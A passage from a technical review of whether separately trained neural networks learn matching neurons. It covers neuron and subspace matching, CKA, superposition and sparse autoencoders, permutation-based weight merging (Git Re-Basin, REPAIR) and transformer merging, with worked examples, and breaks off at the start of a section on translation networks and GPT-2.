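Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the specific axes within them, the second of the three outcomes they had considered. Their clustering is only weak evidence for this. The algorithm returns however many groups the user asks for (40 in conv1 and 100 in the other layers, before further splitting), and the researchers did not compare the groups' similarity with a chance level. Two groups can also respond to similar images without spanning the same subspace. Showing that they span the same one would require predicting each group's activations from the other's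 and measuring the error. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) replaced these clusters with exact definitions of matching groups.

### Average activations

Li and colleagues also compared the average activations of channels in all four networks. Within a layer, the most active channels averaged ten to a hundred times the activation of the least active. When the researchers sorted each network's channels from most to least active, the four curves of average activation nearly coincided, except among the most active channels. The most active conv2 channel averaged 49 in one network and 120 in another.

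Although the curves are similar, the most active channels differed between networks. In conv1, channels that respond to broad, smooth patterns were generally more active than those that respond to fine detail, probably because natural images contain more broad, smooth patterns. But the two most active channels in Net1 responded to uniform patches of black or light blue, and none of the top eight channels in Net2 or Net3 did. The most active edge detector was horizontal in two networks and vertical in the other two. In conv2, the most active channel in Net1 responded to horizontal lines and averaged about 122, while similar channels in Net2 and Net4 averaged about 27.

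The overall distribution of activity in a layer is therefore much more similar across networks than the activity levels of corresponding neurons. Under a scale-dependent similarity measure, the horizontal-line channels in conv2 would have appeared very different.

### A code between local and distributed

Li and colleagues took their results as evidence about the type of code. If every neuron had a close one-to-one partner, they would have inferred a local code across the whole layer. If predicting a neuron had required nearly all neurons of the other network, they would have inferred a fully distributed code, in which a neuron is just one of many axes for a large space. In the first two layers, some neurons matched one to one, which suggested a local code, while others could be predicted only from small groups of neurons, which suggested a "slightly distributed" code. They added this argument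 later. The workshop version they presented in December 2015 included the matching and the spectral clustering, but not the sparse mapping.

The close matches in conv1 are good evidence that single neurons are not arbitrary axes. If any rotation of a layer worked equally well, two runs would hardly ever produce neurons with a correlation near 1. The lack of a match is weaker evidence that a neuron is an arbitrary axis. The neuron could be part of a distributed code, or it could represent by itself a rare feature that its network happened to learn. Comparing it with a second network cannot distinguish these cases if the second network never learned the feature.

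Other researchers have tested how much single neurons matter within one network. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing a single unit affected particular image categories more selectively than removing a random direction did. The advantage of units over random directions was small for overall accuracy.

In conv3 to conv5, the sparse mapping failed even with all channels available, so it cannot show whether the networks represent the same content along different axes or represent different content. Liang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond*, give better evidence for AlexNet's later layers. They trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights on photographs of 200 bird species and reconstructed the features of one network from those of the other. A linear mapping explained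 about 82% of the variance in conv4 and 69% in conv5. Adding nonlinear steps raised these figures to 91.4% and 88.4%.

So two AlexNets can have mostly the same content in conv4 even if few of their channels match, although this agreement on birds may not extend to the much broader ImageNet. The reconstruction also does not show how many channels each prediction needs. When Csiszárik and colleagues used an L1 penalty in experiments on their own networks, the accuracy of directly fitted mappings dropped sharply once about 80 to 90% of the weights were zero. They concluded that two networks' representations are usually related in a more complex way than by pairs of matching neurons.

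Later papers cite the 2015 study for opposite conclusions. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites it as early evidence that networks learn individually similar features and shared subspaces. *Non-uniqueness Phenomenon of Object Representation in Modeling IT Cortex* cites it as evidence that networks with similar accuracy have largely different representations, especially in deeper layers. The percentages for single neurons support either description, depending on the layer. For groups of neurons in the deeper layers, though, the evidence for largely different representations comes partly from mappings that may have failed because of the training.

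### One pair of networks and one architecture

Li and colleagues trained four networks, but the shares of matched neurons come from a single pair. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, give an idea of how much pairs can differ. They trained ten copies of a small image classifier, All-CNN-C, from different seeds and compared all 45 pairs. For each network, they computed the distances between its responses to different images. They then measured how much of the variation in these distances two networks share, without comparing individual neurons.

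In the last layer of All-CNN-C, the average was 44.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 42.9 to 45.5%. With 45 pairs, an interval this narrow implies that single pairs typically deviate from the average by only four or five percentage points. If neuron matching varies about as little, a second pair of AlexNets would have given somewhat different percentages in 2015, but still a large gap between conv1 and conv4. Mehrer and colleagues nevertheless advise neuroscientists to base conclusions on groups of networks.

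Li and colleagues also had no baseline for similarity that does not depend on the neuron axes, so the same cut-off of 0.5 may be harder to reach in one layer than in another. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, added such baselines for two newer families of image classifiers, ResNet and VGG. One-to-one similarity again fell with depth but stayed above that of untrained networks. Randomly rotating one network's axes almost always lowered the similarity. In a ResNet-18, layer scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 before the rotation and from 0.15 to 0.58 after it. The drop varied greatly, and in one layer of a ResNet-50 the original axes were less than 3% better than random ones.

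Li and colleagues collected activation statistics for AlexNet's fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, which have 4,096 neurons each, but reported matches only for the 1,376 convolutional channels. Mehrer and colleagues also trained ten copies of an AlexNet on ImageNet and found the least agreement between them in fc6, where the networks shared 62% of the variation in distances.

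## Comparing groups of neurons instead of single ones

Suppose one network spreads its response to faces over three neurons and another spreads it over four. A neuron in the first network may then have no close match in the second, even if both networks hold the same information about faces. To find out whether they do, researchers have to compare the group of three with the group of four.

In the smallest example, each network has two neurons, and network A's neurons are the sum and the difference of network B's. The table lists their activations on four inputs, with each neuron's average subtracted.

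| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| B2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| A1 = B1 + B2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| A2 = B1 − B2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

A1 has a correlation of 0.71 with both B1 and B2. A2 has a correlation of 0.71 with B1 and −0.71 with B2. With a cut-off of 0.5, both of A's neurons have a match, and with a cut-off of 0.8, neither does. The two pairs span the same subspace, since half of A1 + A2 is exactly B1 and half of A1 − A2 is exactly B2, but neither cut-off reveals this.

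### Maximum and simple matches

Liwei Wang, Lunjia Hu and colleagues defined such group matches precisely in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018). One of them, John Hopcroft, had also worked on the 2015 study of AlexNets. They describe each neuron v by its activation vector z_v, the list of its activations on all test inputs. Let X be a set of neurons in one network and Y a set of neurons in the same layer of another. For a tolerance ε of at least 0 and below 1, X and Y form an ε-approximate match if

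dist(z_x, span(Y)) ≤ ε |z_x| for every x in X, and
dist(z_y, span(X)) ≤ ε |z_y| for every y in Y.

Here span(Y) is the subspace spanned by the neurons in Y, and the distance is the length of the error left after predicting a neuron as well as possible with a weighted sum of the neurons in the other set. This error can be at most ε times the neuron's length. If ε is zero, both sets span the same subspace. The next layer starts by taking weighted sums of these activations, so it could then get the same information from either set.

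In the example, A1 and B1 match on their own only if ε is at least 0.71, because the best multiple of B1 leaves half of A1's squared length unexplained. The two pairs together match with ε = 0. The sets can also differ in size. If network B had a third neuron nearly identical to B1, its three neurons would approximately match A's two.

Combining two matches always gives another match, since adding neurons to a set never makes predictions from it worse. There is therefore a single largest match, the maximum match, which contains all the others. To find it, the algorithm starts with all neurons of both layers and deletes every neuron in the first layer that the second layer cannot predict within the tolerance. It then does the same for the second layer, using only the neurons left in the first, and repeats both steps until neither deletes any more neurons. It never deletes a neuron of the maximum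 match, because the neurons needed to predict it are always still there.

One deletion can cause others. Suppose p, q and r are unrelated patterns, network A has neurons p and q, and network B has neurons p + r, r and q. At first p stays, because subtracting r from p + r gives p exactly. At a low tolerance, p + r and r then drop out because A has nothing that resembles r. In the next round p drops out, because the only neuron left in B is q. The researchers measure overall similarity as the share of neurons in both layers that belong to the maximum match. Here only the two q neurons remain out of five, so the similarity is 40%.

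The maximum match does not show whether neurons correspond one to one or only in groups, so Wang and colleagues define a simple match as one that is not a combination of smaller matches. If every neuron had its own counterpart, the simple matches would be single pairs. The sum-and-difference neurons form one simple match with two neurons on each side. If all simple matches are large, the networks correspond only between large groups of neurons.

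To find a simple match that contains a target neuron, the algorithm starts from the maximum match and tries removing each of the other neurons in turn. It keeps a removal only if the target neuron still belongs to a match among the neurons that remain. This is fast, but when the tolerance is above zero, a neuron can belong to exponentially many simple matches in the worst case. The researchers therefore ran a randomized version several times and used the matches it found to estimate the distribution of simple match sizes.

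### Low similarity in the convolutional layers

Wang and colleagues tested two families of image classifiers, VGG and ResNet, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They trained five networks from different seeds for each experiment and averaged the similarity over all pairs. The similarity varied little between pairs. The networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 91.1% for the smallest VGG to 95.3% for a 34-layer ResNet. They used activations after the ReLU and repeated the analysis with several tolerances.

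In most convolutional layers, very few neurons belonged to the maximum match, and in deep networks almost none did. Layers near the input and the output were often more similar. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the shared input images, the small number of weights in each early filter, and the need for two accurate networks to produce similar outputs. In a VGG trained on ImageNet, the layers near the output were not more similar, which they attributed to the network's lower accuracy. Even where overall similarity was high, there were few small simple matches. The researchers concluded that almost no single neurons or small groups had learned similar representations.

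Pairs of untrained networks also had some similarity, probably because their random weights came from the same distribution. A score above zero is therefore not enough to show that two networks have learned the same thing. Wang and colleagues were unsure whether the low scores meant that the networks learn different representations or that subspace matching is a poor way to measure similarity.

### Why other measures give higher scores

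These results seem to contradict Li and colleagues' 2015 study, which found close partners for many first-layer neurons and concluded that networks share small subspaces. Much of the difference comes from what each study counts as a match. If two neurons' activations are measured from their averages and have a correlation of r, fitting one neuron to the other leaves a relative error of √(1 − r²).

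| Correlation | Variance left unexplained | Tolerance needed for a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 0.87 |
| 0.71 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.31 |

Many pairs that pass the 2015 cut-off of 0.5 would fail at a tolerance of, say, 0.4. The linear mappings that Liang and colleagues fitted between AlexNets explained 82% of the variance in conv4, a relative error of about 0.42. A definition with a fixed tolerance would therefore treat this layer as mostly shared if the tolerance were above 0.42 and mostly different if it were below. The 2015 evidence for shared subspaces was also limited to early layers, since the sparse mapping failed from conv3 onwards.

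A larger gap separates the 2018 results from those of centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. Let X and Y be the activation tables of two layers, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and subtract each column's average. With the simplest version of the measure,

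CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances of all cross-network pairs of neurons (up to a constant that cancels out). Rotating the axes of either layer changes the individual covariances but not this sum. CKA therefore equals 1 for the sum-and-difference neurons, although no two of them are alike.

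Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a 10-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 and checked, for each layer of one network, whether the most similar layer in another was the one at the same depth. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for several variants of canonical correlation analysis, an older method that finds the most correlated directions in two layers. They also found that CKA between seeds approached 1 as the networks got wider. However, the right layer only has to be more similar than the others to be identified, so two matched layers can still differ in much of their content.

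CKA can be high in such cases because it weights each direction by its variance. In an invented example, two layers of 11 neurons share one pattern with a variance of 100, and each layer also has ten patterns of its own with a variance of 1 each. Every neuron mixes the patterns so that the shared one accounts for 91% of its variance. CKA is then 100² / (100² + 10), or 0.999. Predicting any neuron from the other layer leaves 9% of its variance unexplained, a relative error of 0.30. The maximum match therefore includes all neurons at a tolerance of 0.31 and none at 0.29.

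Real networks show a similar pattern. Kornblith and colleagues found that the directions two seeds had in common were mainly those with the largest variance, and that there were far fewer of them than neurons in the layer. In the last layer before the output, which has 64 neurons, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of categories. Two networks can therefore have both high CKA and small maximum matches. They can agree on the few directions in which their activations vary most and disagree on the rest, and most neurons may depend on both the shared and the unshared directions.

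Which of these measures is more informative depends on whether the weak directions matter. Kornblith and colleagues argue for weighting by variance because networks trained by gradient descent learn strong directions first. But a rare feature may have little variance and still be important when it occurs.

The number of test inputs also matters. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, and the inputs' activation vectors are linearly independent, linear combinations of the neurons can reproduce any list of activations on those inputs. Two such layers therefore match exactly, whatever they have learned. Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that similarity measures unaffected by invertible linear transformations are uninformative in this situation. Wang and colleagues counted every image position in convolutional layers as a separate input, which gave them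 many more inputs but requires two networks to agree at each position to match.

### When networks combine the same features differently

Superposition can lower scores even on measures that ignore the choice of axes. In the earlier example, only two neurons store the features for dogs, cars and night scenes. Network A has a "dog or night" neuron and a "car or night" neuron, while network B has a "dog or car" neuron and a "car or night" neuron. If the three features are unrelated and equally strong, and each activation is the sum of its features, A's "dog or night" neuron has a correlation of 0.5 with each of B's neurons. The best weighted sum of B's neurons explains only a third of that neuron's variance. The networks store the same three features, but their neurons span different subspaces, so the networks differ by more than a change of axes.

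Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how much this lowers neuron-matching scores. For example, a neuron that mixes three unrelated features equally has a correlation of 0.58 with a neuron that responds to only one of them. But if the features are sparse enough and the mixing is suitable, each network's features can in theory be recovered exactly, and matching the recovered features gives a perfect score.

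The researchers used sparse autoencoders to recover features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers called latents, sets all but the k largest to zero, and reconstructs the activations from those k. If training goes well, each latent corresponds to one feature.

The researchers first tried this on toy models with known features. They generated 10.24 million examples with 64 features, each active 10% of the time, and trained pairs of small networks, differing only in their seed, to compress and reconstruct the examples with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. For features that both networks represented, almost every neuron's mix of features had a similarity below 0.5 with its best counterpart in the other network. Matching latents instead of neurons raised the average correlation sharply for 16 and 32 neurons. It came close to 1 with 32 neurons,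 where both networks represented nearly all 64 features. With 8 neurons, matching latents lowered the correlation, which the researchers suspect is because the two networks had few features in common.

They then compared two seeds of a ResNet50 and two of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In the transformer, matching latents gave higher scores than matching neurons in both layers tested, with a larger gain in the deeper one. In the ResNet50, matching latents raised the score in a deep layer but lowered it in an intermediate one. Longon and colleagues suggest that the intermediate layer has simpler features with less superposition, so the autoencoder's errors lower the score more than separating the features raises it.

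Linear regression gave mixed results. One network's latents generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But when latents were predicted from latents, the scores were lower than for neurons in every case except the 32-neuron toy model. If both autoencoders had recovered the same features, the latents should have been easy to predict. Longon and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the combined errors of two imperfect autoencoders, but acknowledge that the autoencoders may also be building new representations instead of separating existing ones.

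Using latents also improved predictions of human brain responses to photographs, by 13.9% for the ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer. This makes it less likely that the gains occur only when comparing artificial networks, but a larger set of sparse variables could help regression for other reasons.

### Superposition and rotation-invariant measures

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to CKA and similar measures. If two networks encode the same n unrelated, equally strong features in m neurons each, and each uses its own random mixture with normally distributed weights, their expected CKA is roughly m / (m + n + 1). With 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features, that is about 0.09, although the networks represent exactly the same features.

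Their simulations agreed with the formula. Two networks that shared all their features but compressed them into fewer neurons sometimes scored lower than two networks that shared only some of their features. The latents of sparse autoencoders trained on the simulated activations recovered most of the lost similarity, provided there were enough neurons for the features to be recoverable.

Liu and colleagues also tested two pretrained image models, DINO and CLIP. In most layers and model pairs, one model's latents predicted the other's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. The design favours this result because the researchers trained the two autoencoders jointly, so each model's latents learned partly to reconstruct the other model's activations, and because there were twice as many latents as neurons. DINO and CLIP also differ in more than their seed, so the test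 provides little evidence about how much networks share when they differ only in seed.

These theoretical scores are based on the assumption that each network mixes features in its own unrelated way. Liu and colleagues point out that networks with the same design may mix them similarly, which would raise the scores. They also cite evidence from neuroscience that some cells, such as those selective for faces, recur across individuals and species, which suggests that prominent features reliably get their own neurons. Longon and colleagues also raise the possibility that networks converge on similar mixtures, in which case even a polysemantic neuron could recur across seeds.

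## Reordering neurons to merge separately trained networks

Matching neurons by their activations leaves both networks unchanged. A more demanding use of a match is to merge the networks by averaging their weights entry by entry, then check whether the result still works. A merged network also needs no more memory or computation than either original, whereas an ensemble, which averages the two networks' outputs, has to store and run both.

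Directly averaging the weights of networks often works if they were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. It normally fails for networks trained from different seeds, because weights in the same position belong to unrelated neurons.

### Averaging two copies of the same function

Plain averaging can fail even if both networks have learned the same neurons. The network in the earlier example has two neurons, ReLU(2x − 1) with an output weight of 5 and ReLU(−x + 4) with an output weight of 10. If a second network has the same neurons in the opposite order, averaging the weights gives both neurons an input weight of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, a bias of (−1 + 4)/2 = 1.5 and an output weight of (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5. The merged network then has two copies of a neuron that neither original had.

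| Input x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of either original | 40 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Output of the plain average | 22.5 | 30 | 37.5 | 45 | 52.5 |
| Output of the average after swapping the second network's neurons | 40 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Researchers measure such failures with the loss barrier. Let L(θ) be the loss of a network with weights θ. Moving λ from 0 to 1 traces a straight line from network A to network B, and the barrier is the largest rise in loss along it:

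barrier(A, B) = max over λ of [ L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ((1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B)) ]

In the example, suppose the desired outputs are those of the original networks, and the loss is the average squared error over the five inputs. Both original networks then have a loss of zero. The plain average, at λ = 0.5, has a loss of (17.5² + 5² + 2.5² + 10² + 17.5²)/5 = 148.75. This is the highest loss on the line, so it equals the barrier. If we swap the second network's neurons first, every point on the line is the same network and the barrier is zero.

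Two networks with a barrier near zero are called linearly mode connected. Real networks from different seeds are never exact reorderings of each other, so reordering can at best bring the barrier close to zero.

### Finding the right order

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, proposed three ways of finding the order. **Activation matching** is close to the one-to-one matching that Li and colleagues used in 2015. Let Z_A and Z_B hold the activations of one layer in the two networks, with one row per neuron and one column per input. The method looks for the reordering P that minimizes

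‖Z_A − P Z_B‖²

Reordering the rows of Z_B does not change their total size, so minimizing this distance is the same as maximizing the summed products of paired neurons' activations. This is a linear assignment problem that can be solved independently for each layer. Ainsworth and colleagues found that correlations worked equally well in place of these products.

**Weight matching** uses no data. It scores a pair of neurons by multiplying their corresponding weights and adding up the products. In the example, the first network's neurons have the weights (2, −1, 5) and (−1, 4, 10), listed as input weight, bias and output weight, and the second network has the same lists in the opposite order. Keeping the order gives a total score of 44 + 44 = 88, and swapping gives 30 + 117 = 147, so the method swaps the neurons.

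Deeper networks make this harder. A neuron's input weights follow the order of the previous layer's neurons, and its output weights feed the next layer's neurons. Reordering one layer therefore changes the scores in its neighbours. Finding the best orders for all layers together is NP-hard as soon as there are two hidden layers, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Ainsworth and colleagues approximate the solution with a series of assignment problems:

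1. Start with every layer in its original order.
2. Choose a hidden layer and hold the order of all other layers fixed. Score every pair of neurons by their input and output weights, and solve the assignment problem for this layer.
3. Do the same for the other hidden layers, in random order, and repeat the whole pass until no order changes.

No step lowers the total score, so the procedure eventually stops, though not necessarily at the best solution. It takes seconds to a few minutes.

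The third method, the **straight-through estimator**, uses gradient descent to search for a neuron order that gives the merged network a low loss. It produced the lowest barriers, though by a fairly small margin, and required by far the most computation.

An earlier method, from Singh and Jaggi's *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport* (2019), allowed looser matches. It treats each layer's neurons as piles of material to move onto the other network's neurons over the shortest total distance. The solution is a transport plan, a table of how much of each neuron goes to each neuron of the other network. As *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport* (2023) explains, the plan can be a strict assignment or a soft one that divides a neuron among several partners. Soft assignment suits networks that use different numbers of neurons for the same content.

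### The conjecture that all solutions connect

In 2021, Rahim Entezari, Hanie Sedghi and colleagues conjectured that nearly all solutions found by ordinary training are linearly mode connected if the networks are wide enough and their neurons can be reordered. If so, most of the apparent variety among trained networks comes from the order of their neurons. According to *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022), the evidence from Entezari and colleagues came mainly from wide fully connected networks trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, for which they found orders with a barrier of nearly zero. The barrier shrank with width but rose sharply with depth, and was already large for networks of more than a few layers.

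Ainsworth and colleagues reached a zero barrier on MNIST with all three methods. They also reported the first zero barrier between two independently trained ResNets, using very wide versions of a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. At the standard width, none of the methods removed the barrier. On ImageNet, reordering lowered the barrier by 67% compared with plain averaging.

Their other experiments suggest that connectivity depends on training. The researchers could not find it early in training, and it appeared only gradually. They also constructed a set of weights, not found by ordinary training, that no reordering could connect to another solution. This example does not contradict the conjecture, which covers only solutions that training finds.

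The conjecture is almost impossible to refute by experiment. The neurons of a ResNet50 can be ordered in about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ ways, so failing to find a good order does not show that none exists.

Most of the evidence also concerns two networks at a time. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes weak connectivity, where some reordering of neurons connects each pair of networks, from strong connectivity, where a single reordering of each network connects it with all the others. The paper argues that existing evidence supported only the weak version. In its experiments, the barriers among three networks fell as the networks got wider, which it presents as the first evidence that strong connectivity may be possible.

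### Why merged networks lose their signal

Deep networks of ordinary width still merged badly after reordering. Jordan and colleagues, who include all four proponents of the conjecture, traced much of the problem to a shrinking signal. Consider a first-layer neuron with input X₁ to its nonlinearity in one network and X₂ in its matched partner. In the merged network, its input is the average of the two. If both vary equally and their correlation is r, then

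Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = (0.5 + 0.5r) · Var(X₁)

If two matched neurons are perfectly correlated (r = 1), merging them leaves the variance unchanged. Jordan and colleagues found that matched neurons typically have a correlation of only about 0.4, so the merged neuron keeps 70% of the variance. This calculation is exact only for the first layer, but they expected the loss to compound with depth, and their measurements agree. In a merged network of 35 fully connected layers, the variance fell to almost zero by the last layer. The activations there hardly depended on the input, so the network could no longer tell images apart.

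Their remedy, REPAIR, rescales and shifts each channel of the merged network so that its mean and standard deviation match the averages from the two original networks. This takes about 5,000 training examples and no further training. The table shows the accuracy of the network halfway between two separately trained ones.

| Networks | Reordered only | Reordered and rescaled | Remaining loss of accuracy |
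|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% | about 1.5 points |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% | 20.1 points |
| ResNet50 of double width, ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% | 12.9 points |

For comparison, Singh and Jaggi's transport method reached 77.0% with ResNet18s on CIFAR-10.

The shrinking signal also explains why Ainsworth and colleagues found zero barriers between ResNets when Singh and Jaggi had not. Standard ResNets use batch normalization, which applies a fixed rescaling after training, so the drop in variance accumulates from layer to layer. Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced it with layer normalization, which rescales the activations for each input and can offset part of the drop. In 20-layer ResNets of eight times the normal width, Jordan and colleagues got 90.3% accuracy from reordering alone with layer normalization, but 32.3% with batch normalization. Adding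 rescaling raised these to 93.2% and 94.4%.

Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling goes beyond what the conjecture allows, since the merged network is no longer a plain average of two reordered networks. Their results show that much of the barrier was a correctable side effect of averaging, but not that the straight line itself has low loss at practical widths.

### Merging transformers

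Transformers have more complicated connections than the networks in these experiments. Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, worked with five versions of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. The five versions, which form ten pairs, differ in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. The method reorders neurons by correlating their activations, but treats each part of the transformer differently.

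MLP layers are the simplest to reorder, since each can have its own order. Attention layers are split into several heads, each of which handles its own block of numbers, and moving a number from one head to another would change what the network computes. Verma and Elbayad therefore find the best order within every possible pair of heads, one from each network, then solve a second assignment problem to decide which heads to pair.

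The residual stream restricts reordering the most. Every layer adds to it, so all layers have to use the same order for its coordinates, from the first word vectors to the final output. Verma and Elbayad suggest this may be one reason transformers are hard to align.

This restriction affects the MLP neurons too. Their input and output weights are written in the coordinates of the residual stream, and two networks may store the same information in the stream along different axes. Two MLP neurons could then activate on the same words and still have weights that look unrelated. Reordering coordinates cannot undo a rotation, so averaging these weights would damage both neurons. A high barrier between two transformers may therefore be weak evidence of how well their MLP neurons match by activation.

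Verma and Elbayad report that their method gives consistently lower barriers than plain averaging, both on the original task and after fine-tuning on language-understanding tests. They claim less than the zero barriers reported for wide ResNets. Researchers are still proposing new methods for transformers, such as the one in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026).

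### Symmetries wider than reordering

Narrow networks are hard to merge, although their training proceeds similarly across seeds. Ainsworth and colleagues suggested that either their methods miss good orderings of the neurons or the networks differ by something other than a reordering. They suspected that linear maps relate the activations of two networks, but that these maps can be permutations only in the limit of infinite width. If so, two narrow networks would span the same subspace along different axes.

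These wider symmetries can matter a lot in networks without nonlinearities, whose hidden layers one can rotate and stretch freely. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) shows that, after a suitable reordering of neurons, a possibly curved path of zero loss connects any two perfect solutions of a linear network whose weight matrices are invertible. The reordering only has to give a certain determinant the right sign, and swapping any two neurons changes that sign. The two networks can therefore be connected even if no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other.

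Some researchers instead make neurons non-interchangeable by freezing a random subset of each neuron's weights at values that are the same in every training run. Some of these networks merge without any reordering, while others do not. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst et al., 2026) attributes the difference to the data. If a neuron receives no input from one pixel of an image, it may be able to recover that pixel's value from correlated neighbours. Two neurons with different frozen weights can then compute the same functions on all realistic inputs, so they may still be interchangeable in practice.

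One neuron may still need much larger weights than another to compute a given function, and training usually favours small weights. If the difference is large enough, every training run should assign that function to the same neuron. Neuron 5 in one network would then correspond to neuron 5 in the other, and the networks could be averaged without first matching their neurons. Bürgin and colleagues also note that alignment methods now cover richer transformations than reordering, citing 2025 work by Theus and colleagues.

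### How much a low barrier proves

A successful merge does not prove that two networks have the same neurons. The merged ResNet18 reached 94.1% accuracy after rescaling, but Jordan and colleagues report a typical correlation of about 0.4 between paired neurons. At that level, the best linear prediction of a neuron from its partner leaves about 84% of its variance unexplained. The correlation is also below the cut-off of 0.5 that Li and colleagues used in 2015, though individual layers can differ widely from the typical value, as they did in the AlexNets.

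In Dravid and colleagues' simple model of matched neurons, a correlation of 0.4 means that the two neurons share 40% of their variance and 60% is unrelated. Averaging them keeps the shared part and halves the variance of the unrelated part, which leaves 40% + 30% = 70% of the original variance, the same figure as before. If the shared signals contain most of the information the network needs to classify images, the merged network can work well even though the neurons in each pair are mostly different.

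In *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024) found a similar pattern in the weights. If matching worked by making the two networks nearly identical, it would greatly reduce the distance between their weights. The table shows the barriers and the reduction in distance for two of the methods. A negative barrier means the merged network has a lower loss than the originals.

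| Network, data | Barrier, weight matching | Reduction in distance | Barrier, straight-through | Reduction in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 6.6% | 0.060 | about 0% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.167 | 7.0% | 0.119 | about 0% |
| Fully connected, clothing pictures | −0.183 | 17.9% | −0.342 | 2.9% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | −0.033 | 20.3% | −0.037 | 8.9% |

To explain how weight matching works despite this, Ito and colleagues decompose each weight matrix W as

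W = Σᵢ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

For each i, the layer measures how strongly the input contains the pattern vᵢ, scales this by the singular value sᵢ, and adds that much of the pattern uᵢ to the output. The singular values were nearly the same across ten networks trained from different seeds, but the patterns differed. Weight matching mainly aligned the patterns that had the largest singular values. The inputs to hidden layers also pointed mostly along these patterns, so matching those patterns was enough to preserve much of what each layer computes.

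Each of these patterns usually involves many neurons, so two networks can agree on the strongest ones without sharing any nearly identical neurons. Even the strong patterns were far from fully aligned, with VGG11 and ResNet20 scoring at most about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment. The straight-through method gave scores below 0.04 but still produced low barriers, so it must find good neuron orders without relying on this alignment.

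This difference is clearer with three networks. Ito and colleagues matched networks B and C separately to A, then measured the barrier between B and C, which neither method had tried to lower. The barrier was smaller with weight matching, which had also partly aligned B and C with each other. This suggests that weight matching finds structure that all three networks share. A neuron order that only lowers the barrier between one pair is weaker evidence of shared structure.

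Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that sufficiently wide networks merge without any reordering. This complicates the usual explanation that wide networks merge more easily because they have more possible neuron orders, and so a better chance that one of them works. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points for a VGG-11 widened 16 times and 2.7 points for a ResNet-20 widened 32 times, compared with 7.0 and 5.1 points after weight matching. Even shuffling the neurons at random before averaging lowered accuracy only slightly.

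This works because most neurons in these wide networks are nearly inactive. Suppose, for example, that each layer has 1,000 neurons, and that network A uses 50 of them and network B uses a different 50. Averaging halves the weights of both groups, but the groups barely affect each other, so the merged network behaves like an ensemble of the two originals. Each layer halves the signal again, so the output scores become very small, but the category with the highest score stays the same. Rescaling the scores brings the loss barrier close to zero as well.

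The effect depends on strong weight decay, a training penalty that pushes weights towards zero. With a penalty 30 times weaker, the barriers were large again. A low barrier between very wide networks is therefore evidence of matching neurons only if averaging the same networks without reordering fails. It did fail in Ainsworth and colleagues' experiments, so the neuron orders they found must have captured some real correspondence between the networks.

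## How many neurons recur across GPT-2 models trained from different seeds

The early matching experiments used image classifiers. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) extended matching to translation networks in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*. They ranked each network's neurons by how well they match neurons in other trained networks, then removed neurons from either end of the ranking to see how much the translations suffered. They did not count how many neurons recur, but Gurnee and colleagues later did so for GPT-2.

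### Removing shared neurons from translation networks

Bau and colleagues trained 18 LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word and update a running state. They trained three to translate English into each of Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and three more to reproduce the English input. The three networks for each language learned from different sets of 500,000 sentences from United Nations documents. Changing the training data is a bigger change than changing the seed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the seed.

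The researchers expected different networks to learn similar properties, and therefore to develop similar important neurons. They ranked the 500 neurons in the top layer of each network's encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, in four ways:

- by the highest correlation with any neuron in any other network;
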